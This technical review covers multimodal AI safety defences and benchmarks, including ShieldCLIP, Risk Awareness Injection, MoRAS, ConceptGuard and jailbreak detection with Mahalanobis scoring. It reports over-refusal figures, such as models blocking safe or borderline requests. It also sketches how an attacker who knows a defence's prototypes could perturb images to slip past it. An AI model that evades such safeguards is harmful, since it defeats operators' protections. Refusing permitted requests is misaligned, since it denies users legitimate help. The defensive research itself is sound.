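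The researchers used NudeNet and Q16 both to label ShieldCLIP's training images and to evaluate the generated images. A separate guard model ranked the encoders in the same order on I2P, with rates from 24.8% for CLIP to 1.8% for ShieldCLIP. The new data and the new losses both helped. Safe-CLIP trained on the new data reached 8.1% on I2P, and ShieldCLIP trained on the old data reached 7.4%. MMA and Ring-A-Bell include prompts designed to get past safeguards, but because they are existing collections, they don't show how ShieldCLIP would perform against an attacker who knew its encoder.

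Redirection can also affect ordinary recognition. In the tests of HySAC, the researchers matched images to class names in five standard collections:

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | VOC | Caltech-101 | KITTI | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 88.9 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 29.4 | 22.8 |
| HySAC | 93.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 32.6 | 23.2 |

Safe-CLIP lost 1.8 to 6.7 points on the three collections that CLIP handled well and gained on the two where CLIP did poorly. HySAC lost less. According to Poppi and colleagues, SafeR-CLIP recovers some of the accuracy lost to stronger redirection.

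ShieldCLIP measured the loss in image quality using FID, a statistical comparison of generated and real images in which lower is better. With weights that favoured preserving the original embeddings, FID was 15.1 and 3.3% of images generated from unsafe prompts in the new dataset were harmful. The chosen weights gave 17.8 and 1.0%, and the strongest redirection gave 19.6 and 0.7%. Redirection stronger than the chosen setting therefore lowered image quality while preventing few additional harmful images.

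### Does redirection hide unsafe inputs from a classifier?

A prototype-based classifier needs safe and unsafe inputs to have different embeddings, while redirection tries to make them the same. Let $x$ be the redirected embedding of an unsafe prompt and $y$ that of its safe counterpart, both scaled to length 1. As with FARE, the distance between the two embeddings limits how much their scores against any prototype $p$ can differ:

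$$|\cos(x,p)-\cos(y,p)|\le\|x-y\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(x,y)}$$

If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their scores can still differ by up to 0.14, which would be enough for a well-placed prototype to separate them. At 0.9998, the limit is 0.02. Redirection therefore has to be almost perfect to remove the signal completely, but much less precise redirection can weaken the signal for prototypes that aren't placed to detect the remaining difference.

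The appendix to *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* reports how many of the five nearest neighbours of each of 23,172 prompts had the same label, safe or unsafe. The share was 91% with HySAC, 78% with CLIP and 60% with Safe-CLIP. A random mixture of equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts would give about 50%, so Safe-CLIP had lost most of the signal that a nearest-neighbour classifier would use. The test covered only prompts, and a learned classifier might still find differences that nearest neighbours don't reveal.

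Neither paper tests prototype-based classifiers on SafeR-CLIP or ShieldCLIP embeddings, so any claim that these newer encoders have the same effect is an inference. ShieldCLIP redirects unsafe inputs more successfully than Safe-CLIP, so it may leave even less for a classifier to detect. SafeR-CLIP moves embeddings a shorter distance, so it might preserve more of that signal.

This matters for prompt filters such as Latent Guard and InGuard, which reuse the generator's text encoder. An operator who replaced that encoder with ShieldCLIP would have to retest the filter, and might need to keep the original encoder running to detect and record unsafe requests.

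## Risk Awareness Injection: scoring parts of an image

Most of the image classifiers described so far compress a whole picture into one embedding, so dilution can hide a small sensitive detail. A VLM keeps a separate vector for each part of the picture. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each of these vectors with prototypes of unsafe content. (This Wang is not the first author of the InGuard report.) The method, RAI, strengthens the signs of risk inside the VLM, so that the model's own safety training is more likely to make it refuse. RAI doesn't itself decide whether an image is unsafe.

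### How a VLM divides an image

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual design. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and outputs one embedding for each. A small network, the projector, maps each embedding into the space where the language model represents words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. The language model receives them together with the tokens of the user's text, as one sequence:

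$$[\,p_1,\dots,p_n,\;e_1,\dots,e_m\,]$$

Here $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the visual tokens and $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the text tokens. One common version of CLIP splits images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. The encoder also mixes information from the rest of the image into each token, so a visual token isn't quite the same as a small crop.

The language model stores a vector for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. These vectors have the same number of dimensions as the visual tokens, so a program can directly compute the cosine between a patch's token and a word's vector.

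### From keywords to a stronger signal

RAI needs no training and works in four steps:

1. It looks up the stored vectors of nine keywords, such as "violence", "fraud" and "weapons". These vectors, $u_1,\dots,u_9$, are the unsafe prototypes.
2. It computes the cosine $s_{v,k}=\cos(h_v,u_k)$ of every visual token $h_v$ with every prototype. An image with 576 tokens has 5,184 such scores.
3. It selects the tokens that have at least one score above a threshold $\tau$.
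4. It adds the matching prototypes to each selected token, in proportion to their scores:

$$h'_v=h_v+\sum_{k:\;s_{v,k}>\tau}s_{v,k}\,\frac{u_k}{\|u_k\|}$$

RAI does this once, at the language model's first layer, and leaves the text tokens unchanged. The model then answers as usual, and any refusal comes from its own safety training. An operator who wants to block or record unsafe uploads would need a separate rule that turns the scores into a verdict, or one of the detectors that derive a verdict from a model's internal states.

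Suppose that a token has a cosine of 0.08 with "fraud", that no other score exceeds the threshold, and that the token's vector has length $\ell$. After the addition, its cosine with "fraud" is

$$\frac{s(\ell+1)}{\sqrt{\ell^2+2\ell s^2+s^2}}\approx s\left(1+\frac1\ell\right)$$

With $\ell=1$, the cosine doubles to about 0.16, but with $\ell=10$ it rises only to 0.088. The method therefore affects long vectors much less, and Wang and colleagues don't report the lengths of their models' visual token vectors. The added vector is also smallest when the match is weakest, so the method helps least when content is well hidden.

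Wang and colleagues chose this approach after studying harmful inputs to Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba. When the model answered a harmful request, its visual tokens had lower cosine similarity to the prototypes than when it refused. This difference grew in later layers, but RAI has to select its tokens at the first layer, where the difference is smallest. The comparison covers only harmful inputs, so it doesn't show how well the scores separate harmful pictures from harmless ones.

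### How closely visual tokens match words

For the selection to work, a patch that shows a gun must have a vector close to that of a word like "weapons". Krojer and colleagues tested this kind of match in 15 VLMs. For each visual token, they looked up the five closest word vectors, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the words fitted the image. On average, only 32% of tokens had a fitting word, and the share was below 20% for models built on the language model Qwen2.

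The share rose to 68% when the researchers compared the tokens with the language model's representations of words within a sentence. Visual tokens entering the language model most closely resembled word representations from its middle layers. Prototypes taken from keywords in a sentence might therefore match better than the stored vectors that RAI uses, but Wang and colleagues didn't test such prototypes.

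In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They could often recover the names of objects from visual tokens before the language model had processed them. However, they counted a name as found if it was among the five closest words to any token, which gives 2,880 chances in an image with 576 tokens.

They also found that about 40% of visual tokens carry no information about the particular image, and that a VLM performs just as well without them. These tokens are nearly identical across images. If one matched a prototype, it would do so in almost every image, so an operator should exclude these tokens before setting a threshold.

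### Safety and usefulness

Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. JailBreakV-28K, one of their test collections, pairs such requests with random noise, AI-generated pictures, natural photographs and blank images. The table compares average success rates, in percent, under RAI and ShiftDC, a method that applies one correction for the whole image.

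| Model | No defence | ShiftDC | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.8 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 19.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.6 | 8.8 | 3.2 |

On a collection of harmful requests about videos, RAI lowered the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-VL from 26.6% to 2.0%, while ShiftDC lowered it to 7.0%. On MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image, the rate for LLaVA-1.6 fell from 49.4% to 3.6%. The main text reports a rate of zero for Qwen2-VL on this collection, but the appendix lists 4.7%.

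RAI hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, Qwen3-VL scored 60.1 without a defence, 59.9 with RAI and 57.2 with ShiftDC. RAI added 13% to the average response time, and ShiftDC added 54%. But the usefulness tests consist of general questions, so they don't show whether RAI makes a model refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as a question about a kitchen knife or a medical photograph.

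The safety figures should be treated with caution. The evaluation counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a long list, and a language model judged only the remaining replies. The list includes "harmful" and "illegal", but also "However" and "In fact", so a reply that gave dangerous instructions after a warning would have counted as safe. RAI pushes the model towards words about risk, so this rule may have favoured it. The researchers also used a system prompt that told the models to refuse six kinds of content, and report no results without it.

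The results for blank images are hard to reconcile with the idea that RAI finds risky parts of a picture. A blank image has no risky parts, yet the success rate of one type of request to LLaVA-1.6 fell from 82.0% to 6.6% with such images. RAI changes nothing if no token exceeds the threshold. So either some tokens of a blank image exceed it, or another part of the set-up, such as the system prompt, produced the improvement.

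The comparison on MM-SafetyBench has a different problem, which is that the results are suspiciously regular. For every model, in category after category, the attack success rate with ShiftDC is almost exactly 30% of the rate without a defence. With AdaShield, a method that adds a safety prompt, it is almost exactly 45%. Separate measurements would normally vary more. RAI's own ratio is also nearly constant for DeepSeek-VL, at about 15.3%. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. The ratios vary on JailBreakV-28K, which makes it the better basis for a comparison, but an independent replication would be more convincing than either.

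### Why a few tokens can be enough

A simple calculation shows what separate scores can add. Suppose that 12 of an image's 576 tokens show something sensitive and have a cosine of 0.10 with a prototype, while the others have a cosine of 0.02 (all invented). The average over the whole image is

$$0.02+\frac{12}{576}\times0.08\approx0.022$$

This average is barely higher than the 0.02 of a harmless image. The highest single score is still 0.10, and it would stay there if the sensitive part shrank to one token. With a threshold of 0.05, the highest score would flag the content but the average would not.

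Wang and colleagues tested RAI on Qwen2-VL, changing between 0.5% and 50% of the visual tokens. Changing 0.5% to 1% was enough for an effective defence, which would be about three to six tokens in an image with 576. Changing more tokens improved safety very little and made the model worse at recognising what was in an image. Making the change in later layers also reduced recognition.

RAI's advantage over ShiftDC fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two methods differ in more than how finely they divide the image. ShiftDC also has no keyword prototypes. A cleaner test would apply RAI's formula equally to all tokens, using one average score, and compare the result with standard RAI.

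### More scores mean more false alarms

Every additional score is another chance for a harmless image to exceed the threshold. If each of $n$ tokens has a probability $q$ of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.1\%$ and $n=576$, this is $1-0.999^{576}\approx0.44$. A filter that blocked an image if it flagged even one token would block about 44% of harmless images, despite classifying 99.9% of harmless tokens correctly. A harmless image with 2,304 tokens, four times as many, would have a 90% chance of being blocked.

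The filter would need a false-alarm rate of about one token in 57,000 to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless images with 576 tokens each. A threshold that strict would miss more of the sensitive content. The filter could instead require three flagged tokens. This would cut the share of harmless images flagged from 44% to about 2%, but the filter would then miss sensitive details that cover only one or two tokens.

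False alarms in real images aren't independent, because neighbouring patches often show the same object. If the 576 tokens formed 64 blocks of nine, and the tokens within each block were always flagged together, only about 6% of harmless images would have a false alarm at the same rate per token. Requiring three flagged tokens would then hardly help. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate for whole images, since the rate for single tokens doesn't determine it.

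Early critics of Stable Diffusion's filter proposed cutting a picture into larger regions, which involves the same trade-off with fewer comparisons. With nine regions and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, about 8.6% of harmless images would have at least one flagged region. The encoder also has to run once per region, whereas a single run produces all the visual tokens.

False alarms matter less for RAI than for a filter, because RAI only adds a vector to each flagged token and the model can still answer. The experiment that varied the share of modified tokens supports this, since modifying a few tokens had little effect on accuracy on ordinary images.

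### Evidence that VLMs overlook risky regions

RAI assumes that a VLM has learned to refuse harmful requests but doesn't respond strongly enough to risks in an image. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in LLaVA-1.5. They showed the model photographs of harmless objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as firearms, and asked how to make the item pictured. Then they measured how much attention, or weight, the model gave to each part of the picture when it began its reply. In their examples, the object received little weight.

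They also measured how differently the model represented the two groups. With $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ for the average internal states in the safe and unsafe groups, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ for the spread within each group, the measure is

$$\text{FDR}=(\mu_s-\mu_u)^\top(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

For a single number, this is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the variances. The value was low in most layers, and a prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe requests didn't raise it. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture raised it, and the model also gave more weight to the object. The description may have helped partly because it named the object. When the researchers removed the picture and kept the description, the groups were less distinct than with both, so the picture still contributed.

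Their defence, MoRAS, uses this finding to steer the model according to a risk score for the whole request:

1. The VLM describes the picture in one sentence. MoRAS adds this sentence and a safety prompt to the request.
2. It compares the first three tokens of the model's reply with a prototype of a refusal, which the researchers made from replies to 50 unsafe text requests. The similarity $S$ gives a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1.
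3. The model answers the original request, while MoRAS moves its internal state $h$ towards the prototype $\mu$ for the first three tokens of the answer.

The risk score and the change to the internal state are

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(S-S_b)}},\qquad h'=(1-r)\,h+r\,\mu$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers obtained $S_b=0.712$ and $\alpha=15.955$ from 100 examples. A similarity of 0.60 gives a risk score of 0.14, so the state moves 14% of the way to the refusal prototype. A similarity of 0.85 gives a score of 0.90. MoRAS's behaviour changes gradually as similarity increases, without a sudden change at a threshold.

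The attack success rate for this model fell from 47.2% to 7.6% on SPA-VL, a broad collection of harmful requests with images, and from 59.3% to 2.8% on FigStep, which hides requests as text in pictures. The first step alone, the description and safety prompt, achieved similar rates of 7.1% and 2.8% but lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6. Adding the prototype score returned MM-Vet to 30.5, so the prototypes mainly prevented the safety prompt from making harmless answers worse. MoRAS increased unnecessary refusals from 4.0% to 7.2% on one collection and from 23.4% to 27.7% on a harder one.

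### How a local detail reaches the verdict

Editing visual tokens can work only while the model's judgement still depends on them. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, examined where in three VLMs the judgement depends on these tokens. They made 60 pairs of images that differed in a detail, such as the colour of a traffic light, and paired both images with the same question. The VLM had to distinguish the safe combination of image and question from the unsafe one.

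The researchers then ran the unsafe combination again, but replaced some of the model's internal states at one layer with those from the safe one. If $P_s$ and $P_u$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the two original inputs, and $P'$ is the probability after the replacement, the effect is

$$R=\frac{P'-P_u}{P_s-P_u}$$

A value of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully produced the verdict for the safe input. Replacing the visual tokens of the changed region had a substantial effect in early layers, which faded in later layers. Replacing the last input token then became effective instead, because the model forms its answer from that token. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which replacing the last token had an average effect above 0.5.

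| Model | Number of layers | First layer with an effect above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 |

This supports editing the visual tokens in early layers, as RAI does, since edits in late layers would have little influence on the verdict. It doesn't show that adding a keyword's vector is the right edit, because the experiment copied complete states from a matching safe image. Most of the pairs also differed slightly outside the intended region. The experiment covered only the pairs that each model had judged correctly, which were 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 for the three models in the table.

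Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also found a limit that applies to any method relying on a model's own judgement. At the layers in the table, a simple score computed from the last token predicted each model's verdict with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995. It predicted the correct answer with an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.82, because it also reproduced the model's mistakes. Strengthening a risk signal can help if the model recognises the danger but responds too weakly, but there may be no correct judgement to strengthen if the model has misunderstood the situation.

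### An attacker who knows the prototypes

Wang and colleagues tested RAI only on existing collections of attacks. They report no test against an attacker who knows the prototypes and alters an image to lower its token scores. The random-noise images in JailBreakV-28K are not such a test, because nobody optimised the noise against RAI.

Such an attacker could compute the scores exactly, because the nine keywords and the weights of the tested models are public, but would not know the threshold. The attacker would have to bring the score of every relevant token below it, which could be harder than lowering one score for the whole image. But RAI relies on a small number of tokens, and encoders such as CLIP are sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels. If the attack succeeded, RAI would add nothing, leaving the model as vulnerable as it was without a defence.

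Park and colleagues tested MoRAS on images with adversarial perturbations, using budgets of 16/255 to 64/255 and one setting without a limit. The average attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 43.1% to 14.3%. The perturbations came from an existing attack designed to make a VLM more likely to give harmful answers, not to lower MoRAS's risk score. The result gives little indication of how either method would perform against an attacker who targeted its prototypes.

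## ConceptGuard and VLSU: harm that arises from image and text together

Risk Awareness Injection scores only the image, and a prompt filter such as Latent Guard checks only the text. But an image and a text can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. This matters for VLMs and for video generators that take a starting image and a text describing what should happen next.

### Why two separate scores can miss a harmful pair

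*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A picture shows two $100 bills coming out of a machine, and the caption reads "look like a million bucks". The machine could be a cash counter and the caption is an ordinary compliment, but together they suggest counterfeiting.

Suppose that one classifier scores images for risk and another scores texts, both on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.50. All the scores here are invented:

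| Image | Text | Image score | Text score | Sum | Harmful together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote machine | "Look like a million bucks" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Banknote machine | "How a bank counts its cash" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Person in evening dress | "Look like a million bucks" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

Neither classifier flags anything. The operator could catch the first pair by lowering the image threshold below 0.30, which would also block the second pair, or by lowering the text threshold below 0.10, which would block all three. Adding the scores doesn't help, because the harmless second pair has a higher sum than the harmful first pair.

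Better scores could separate these three pairs, but there are cases that no sum can handle. Let image $A$ be harmful only with text $X$, and image $B$ only with text $Y$. If $f$ scores images, $g$ scores texts and $t$ is the threshold for the sum, catching both harmful pairs requires

$$f(A)+g(X)>t,\qquad f(B)+g(Y)>t$$

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

$$[f(A)+g(Y)]+[f(B)+g(X)]>2t$$

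At least one of the two brackets must exceed $t$, so the classifier also flags a harmless pair. Averaging the image and text embeddings before comparing the result with a prototype has nearly the same limitation, because the dot product with the average is half the sum of the two separate dot products. The classifier needs a score in which the effect of the image depends on the text.

### How ConceptGuard combines the two inputs

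Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, present a system that checks an image and a text before a video generator uses them. It compares the pair with 200 unsafe concepts in five steps:

1. An unmodified CLIP model turns the image, the text and each concept into embeddings of 768 numbers.
2. Two learned matrices map the image and text embeddings into a common space with 256 dimensions.
3. Cross-attention, the operation Latent Guard uses to compare a concept with a prompt, adds information from the text to the image vector and from the image to the text vector. The results are $h'_{\text{img}}$ and $h'_{\text{txt}}$.
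4. A small network $G$, called a gate, assigns a weight to each input. The weights add up to 1, and a final matrix $W$ combines the weighted vectors into one.
5. An attention layer compares the combined vector with each concept $c$. It outputs a vector $v'$ for the pair and a vector $q'$ for the concept, and their cosine is the risk score.

Steps 4 and 5 are

$$(\omega_{\text{img}},\omega_{\text{txt}})=G(h'_{\text{img}},h'_{\text{txt}}),\qquad h=W\,[\,\omega_{\text{img}}h'_{\text{img}}\,;\,\omega_{\text{txt}}h'_{\text{txt}}\,],\qquad s(c)=\cos(v',q')$$

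where the square brackets place the two vectors end to end. If the gate gives the image a weight of 0.8 and the text 0.2, a harmless text has less power to dilute an unsafe image. Since the gate sets both weights after seeing both inputs, the score isn't a simple sum, and ConceptGuard could in principle recognise pairs like the banknote machine and its caption.

The attention layers may contribute less than their name suggests. The formulas use a single vector for the whole image and another for the whole text, so each layer has only one item to attend to, and that item's weight is always 1. The comparison in step 5 would then be an ordinary cosine similarity between the combined vector and each concept's learned prototype. Any detail that CLIP dropped from the image embedding would also be lost before the image and text are combined, whereas token-level scoring could still detect it.

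ConceptGuard acts if the highest concept score exceeds a threshold, which Ma and colleagues set at 9.77. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the threshold must apply to a rescaled score. Training began with a scale of 1/0.07, at which 9.77 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.68, but the scale could change during training.

Instead of refusing the request, ConceptGuard tries to make the video safe. It takes the 15 highest-scoring concepts and removes their directions from the embeddings of the riskiest words in the prompt. If the columns of $E$ are the concept embeddings and $t_i$ is a word's embedding, the new embedding is

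$$t_i^{\text{safe}}=t_i-E(E^\top E)^{-1}E^\top t_i$$

An image editor also changes the starting picture to remove the top concept.

### Training data and results

The training data, ConceptRisk, has 40 examples for each of the 200 concepts, 8,000 in total. The concepts cover sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. For each example, the language model Grok-3 wrote an unsafe image description, an unsafe video prompt and a safe version of both, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the images. Some concepts are single words with harmless everyday meanings, such as "fruit" and "slope", which are listed as slurs. CLIP's embedding of such a word may mostly reflect its everyday meaning, as with "crane" in the first section.

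Ma and colleagues kept a tenth of the data for testing. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly. For pairs with unsafe text, the figures are averages over plain prompts, prompts with synonyms and prompts altered by an existing attack on image generators.

| Method | Both unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only image unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity, text and image | 71.5 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 65.5 |
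| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.3 | 95.7 | 63.7 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.9 | 94.8 | 83.7 | 91.1 |
| Latent Guard plus CLIP similarity for images | 99.2 | 99.2 | 77.3 | 91.9 |
| ConceptGuard | 99.4 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 |

ConceptGuard's lead comes almost entirely from pairs in which only the image is unsafe. On pairs with unsafe text, a retrained Latent Guard combined with a CLIP similarity check on the image did just as well.

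The training and test data contain no pair in which both inputs are safe but the combination is harmful. A pair is labeled unsafe exactly when its image, its text, or both are unsafe, so a perfect image classifier and a perfect text classifier would get every example right without comparing the inputs. The best baseline already checked the image and text separately, but its image check used plain CLIP similarity, with no training on ConceptRisk images. A fairer test of fusion would have paired Latent Guard with an image classifier trained on those images.

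The ablations suggest that training matters more than how the inputs are combined. A trained version of ConceptGuard that averaged the two inputs scored 94.4%, above every baseline. The full model scored 3.2 points higher. Removing cross-attention lowered the full model's score by 0.6 points, and removing the gate lowered it by 1.0.

ConceptGuard also scored 96.0%, compared with 88.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 2,085 pairs based on a separate collection of video prompts. This shows it can handle new subjects, but the researchers again used Grok-3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make the pairs, in the same three combinations.

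In a test of the whole system, the video generator CogVideoX produced harmful videos from 90 of 100 unsafe requests without protection and from 10 with ConceptGuard. Editing only the image reduced the number to 62, because an unsafe prompt can still turn a safe first frame into a harmful scene. A vision-language model judged whether the videos were harmful. The researchers don't report how ConceptGuard changed videos from harmless requests.

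The altered prompts don't show how well ConceptGuard would withstand an attacker who targeted it, because the attack was aimed at image generators and the images' pixels were unchanged. Since ConceptGuard uses ordinary CLIP, adversarial perturbations probably affect it much as they affect the filters in UnsafeBench.

### How VLSU measures joint understanding

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple (2026) examined the combinations that ConceptRisk leaves out. They collected 8,187 real images, each with a text that refers to it. Annotators rated each image, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content mentions a harmful subject without promoting harm, for instance in a history lesson, and a model should respond to it with care.

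The image, the text and the pair are each rated on three levels, which allows 27 combinations, of which 17 occurred. A code such as S-S-U gives the three ratings in that order. The five models in the main comparison chose the right level for about 90% of U-U-U pairs, where everything is unsafe, but for about 20% to 55% of S-S-U pairs, where only the combination is harmful.

Better recognition of single inputs would solve only part of the problem, because in 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated the image and the text correctly on their own. Asking models to describe the image, then the text and then the combination helped the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. Individual annotators reached 91.0 when compared with the majority label.

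The figures for S-S-U pairs are rough. Palaskar and colleagues list only 126 comparisons between annotators for this combination. At about three comparisons per pair, that suggests roughly 40 pairs. An accuracy of 55% on 40 pairs could be off by 15 points in either direction, but the gap to 90% is still too large to be due to chance.

The three-level scale also makes the task harder, because a model that calls a harmful pair borderline gets no credit. On MSTS, an older set of 400 pairs that are also harmful only in combination, models only had to choose between safe and unsafe. GPT-4o flagged 93.3% of these pairs and GPT-5 flagged 89.8%. However, MSTS contains no harmless pairs, so a model that flags everything would score 100%. The open model GLM-4.1V had the highest F1 on MSTS (99.8) and the lowest of all 17 models on VLSU (51.9).

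Slightly more than half of the images and of the texts in VLSU are safe when judged separately, so Saha and colleagues' objection that most are borderline isn't true of the whole collection. But it is a fair criticism of the unsafe pairs in which neither input is unsafe alone. Judging by the annotator comparisons, nearly four fifths of these pairs contain at least one borderline input, which could hint to a model that the pair is unsafe.

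### Refusing too much or too little

Models also made the opposite error on VLSU, often rating a safe or borderline pair too severely because one input looked unsafe. A detector trained on ConceptRisk would learn to do the same, since the dataset treats every request with an unsafe image as unsafe. In VLSU, when an unsafe image is paired with safe text, about 86% of the annotator comparisons are for pairs rated borderline, and the rest are for pairs rated unsafe. However, the two datasets serve different purposes. A question about a violent photograph may be legitimate, but a video that starts from the same photograph will probably be violent too.

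Palaskar and colleagues tested whether instructions could correct these errors by telling two VLMs to be either harmless or helpful. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
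| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

For Gemini 1.5, the helpful instruction cut over-blocking of borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%. The effect resembles raising a classifier's threshold. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused more safe and borderline requests and fewer unsafe ones, so both kinds of error increased.

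Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may handle these requests better. Saha and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open VLMs on MuPHI, a collection of 1,630 captioned images in which any harm arises only from the combination of image and caption. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless images, on which random guessing gives about 50. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1, and the open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3.

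### Does learned fusion cover new combinations?

ConceptGuard's results don't show that it can detect harm that arises only when an image and text are combined. Its design allows for such pairs, but it was never trained to find them. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares safety datasets and also lists ConceptRisk as lacking "composed harm", meaning requests whose inputs are all harmless alone.

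Their own guard model, PerceptGuard, learns from such requests directly. During training, it scores each input separately and then the whole request. If the separate risks are $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and the joint risk is $r_J$, the penalty for a composed-harm request is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;0.2+\max_i r_i-r_J\bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the joint score is at least 0.2 above the highest separate score. If the banknote machine scored 0.30 and its caption 0.10 (invented numbers), the joint score would have to reach 0.50. A second rule keeps the joint score of a harmless request from rising more than 0.05 above its highest separate score, so the same machine with the text about a bank should score at most 0.35. A third rule limits how far harmless inputs can lower the score of a request with one harmful input.

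Adding these rules raised the share of harmful requests that PerceptGuard caught from 71.4% to 76.2%, and further training on explanations and types of attack raised it to 86.1%. The final model flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless requests. This is good evidence that training on joint harm helps, although Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark and the training labels around the same kinds of risk, and most of the benchmark's requests contain at least one input that is harmful on its own.

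Detectors trained on one collection of memes can do much worse on others. Saha and colleagues trained RGCL, an existing detector for hateful memes, on MuPHI. Its macro-F1 was 90.2 on new examples from MuPHI but averaged 37.7 on three other meme collections. A fine-tuned VLM fell from 91.6 to 59.6. Differences in subject and labelling probably explain part of the decline, since two of the other collections concern Covid-19 and politics. Rewarding VLMs for explaining how image and text combine improved results on unfamiliar collections by an average of 2.5 points. That average excludes models trained on one collection with inconsistent labels, most of which got worse.

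Learned fusion most likely handles the kinds of combination in its training data and generalises only partly to others. An operator could use ConceptGuard to find an unsafe image or text within a pair, but would need another check for harm that neither input shows alone. To find out whether ConceptGuard's design could provide that check, researchers would have to retrain it on such pairs and test it on kinds of joint harm left out of training. The test should include the same images and texts in harmless pairings, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a suspicious image or text on its own.

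## Representational Contrastive Scoring: comparing an input with safe and unsafe distributions

ConceptGuard needs extra layers to combine an image with its text. A VLM already combines them when it prepares an answer, so a detector can read the result from the model's internal states. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, December 2025) uses these states to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Its method, RCS, compares each input with distributions of harmless and malicious examples instead of single stored vectors.

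### Measuring distance when a class is varied

A mean vector shows the center of a class but not how far its members spread in each direction. Harmless requests may vary widely in subject but very little in some other respect. Because Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, it can rate a harmless request on a rare subject as more suspicious than a request that is closer to the mean but differs from it in a way harmless requests rarely do.

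The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account. For an embedding $z$ and a class with mean $\mu$, it is

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides the displacement along each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. A displacement of 2 counts as a distance of 2 where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.5 where it is 4.

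Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. Suppose that two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length 1.41, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16, because points where one coordinate rises and the other falls are much rarer in this class.

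### From an internal layer to a score

RCS computes its score in five steps:

1. It runs the image and text through the VLM up to a chosen layer, before the model writes any of its answer.
2. It takes the internal state of the last input token, a vector of about 4,096 numbers.
3. A small trained network projects this vector to 256 numbers.
4. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the result to each harmless and each malicious training dataset, every one of which has its own mean and covariance.
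5. It subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset from the distance to the nearest harmless one, and flags the input if the difference exceeds a threshold.

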